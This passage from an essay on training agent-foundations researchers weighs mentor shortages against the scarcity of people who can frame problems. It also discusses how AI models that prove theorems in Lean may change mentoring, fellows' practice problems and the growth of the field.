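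Kosoy's agenda is the main counterexample to this third view, because a newcomer can work on one of its many open problems without framing a new one. If she is right about the agenda, it needs money, supervision and people who can prove theorems. If the agenda rests on a mistake, more theorems will not fix it, and the field needs someone who can find a better question. People therefore disagree about what the field lacks partly because they disagree about whether existing agendas are any good.

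The shortage of mentors also overlaps with the shortage of people who can frame problems, because a senior theorist, as defined above, is largely someone who can recognize a good problem. But the remedies differ. Paying current mentors to teach more would help immediately if their time is the limit. If too few people can frame problems, the priority is to give promising newcomers several years to learn, which Benson-Tilsen favors.

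The choice also depends on how much time the field has. MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because they thought it would take too long, and training more people is slower still. If a fellow needs five years to become a supervisor, one who starts in January 2027 would begin supervising in 2032. Someone who expects the decisive period to come before then would do better to spend most of their money on existing theorists.

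### What changes when AI proves the theorems

AI models now prove research-level theorems and can write many of their proofs in languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step. In mid-2026, AFFINE's organizers found Claude Fable much better at technical mathematics than Claude 4.8, the model that had impressed Demski.

AI models could relieve supervisors of some routine work. During Dovetail's first round, Altair wanted to pay contractors to write two known theorems about control and regulation in Lean, but gave up because it seemed likely to cost far too much. A model can now do much of that work. Fellows can also ask a model to fill a gap in a proof, look for a counterexample or explain a chapter of functional analysis, without waiting for next week's meeting. Altair thinks a newcomer needs three months to get up to speed, and if models shortened that time, fellows would have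 more of the fellowship left for research.

A checked proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. A computer could verify every line of Cifuentes's theorem about world models without flagging that the result oddly covers a robot to which every state looks the same. Someone had to notice that the theorem's coverage of this case depended on how the goals were defined.

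Faster proofs may even give mentors more work deciding which results matter. Suppose a mentor spends three hours a week on each fellow, two on background and checking proofs and one on deciding which results matter. If AI takes over the first two hours, the mentor could supervise three fellows in the same time. But if each fellow also produces three times as many results, deciding which ones matter takes three hours per fellow, and the mentor saves no time. The benefit depends on whether fellows use AI to understand one problem better or to bring their mentor more theorems.

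Training may suffer if AI systems take over the problems now given to fellows. The projects Kosoy gives her fellows are good practice because the problems are fairly well defined, which also makes them suitable for an AI system. A theorist who mainly wants a lemma proved may soon find it quicker to ask one than to supervise a beginner. Mentors would then have one less reason to take fellows, and fellows would lose the exercises that teach them to tell a useful definition from a useless one. Mentors could still assign the exercises as practice, as university teachers do, but only if they are willing to spend the time on teaching.

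In the growth model, AI could raise s, the number of fellows each mentor can train, while lowering p, the share of fellows who become mentors. If s doubled from four to eight and p stayed at 2%, ten mentors would become about 12 in five years instead of nine. If p also fell to 1%, they would still become nine.

AFFINE expects choosing the right question to become the scarce skill. Developers can train models more easily on tasks whose answers they can check, so models should improve faster at mathematics than at philosophy. This forecast fits how fellows and mentors now divide their work, but the gap may not last. One of the theory streams at MATS is trying to improve AI at this kind of conceptual work. If it succeeds, models could also help frame problems, and human theorists would be needed mainly to decide whether to trust the result.

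The same progress weakens MIRI's reason for leaving the field. Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that the handful of people working on agent foundations could produce results in time. If AI can do in days the proofs that used to take a theorist months, a well-posed problem that looked hopeless in 2024 may now be worth attempting. The reader who drafted the open letter against the closure had similarly argued that this research should be ready for a period when AI could help with it. That period seems to have begun. There are about ten senior theorists to choose the problems, and perhaps three of them regularly teach others how to do it.
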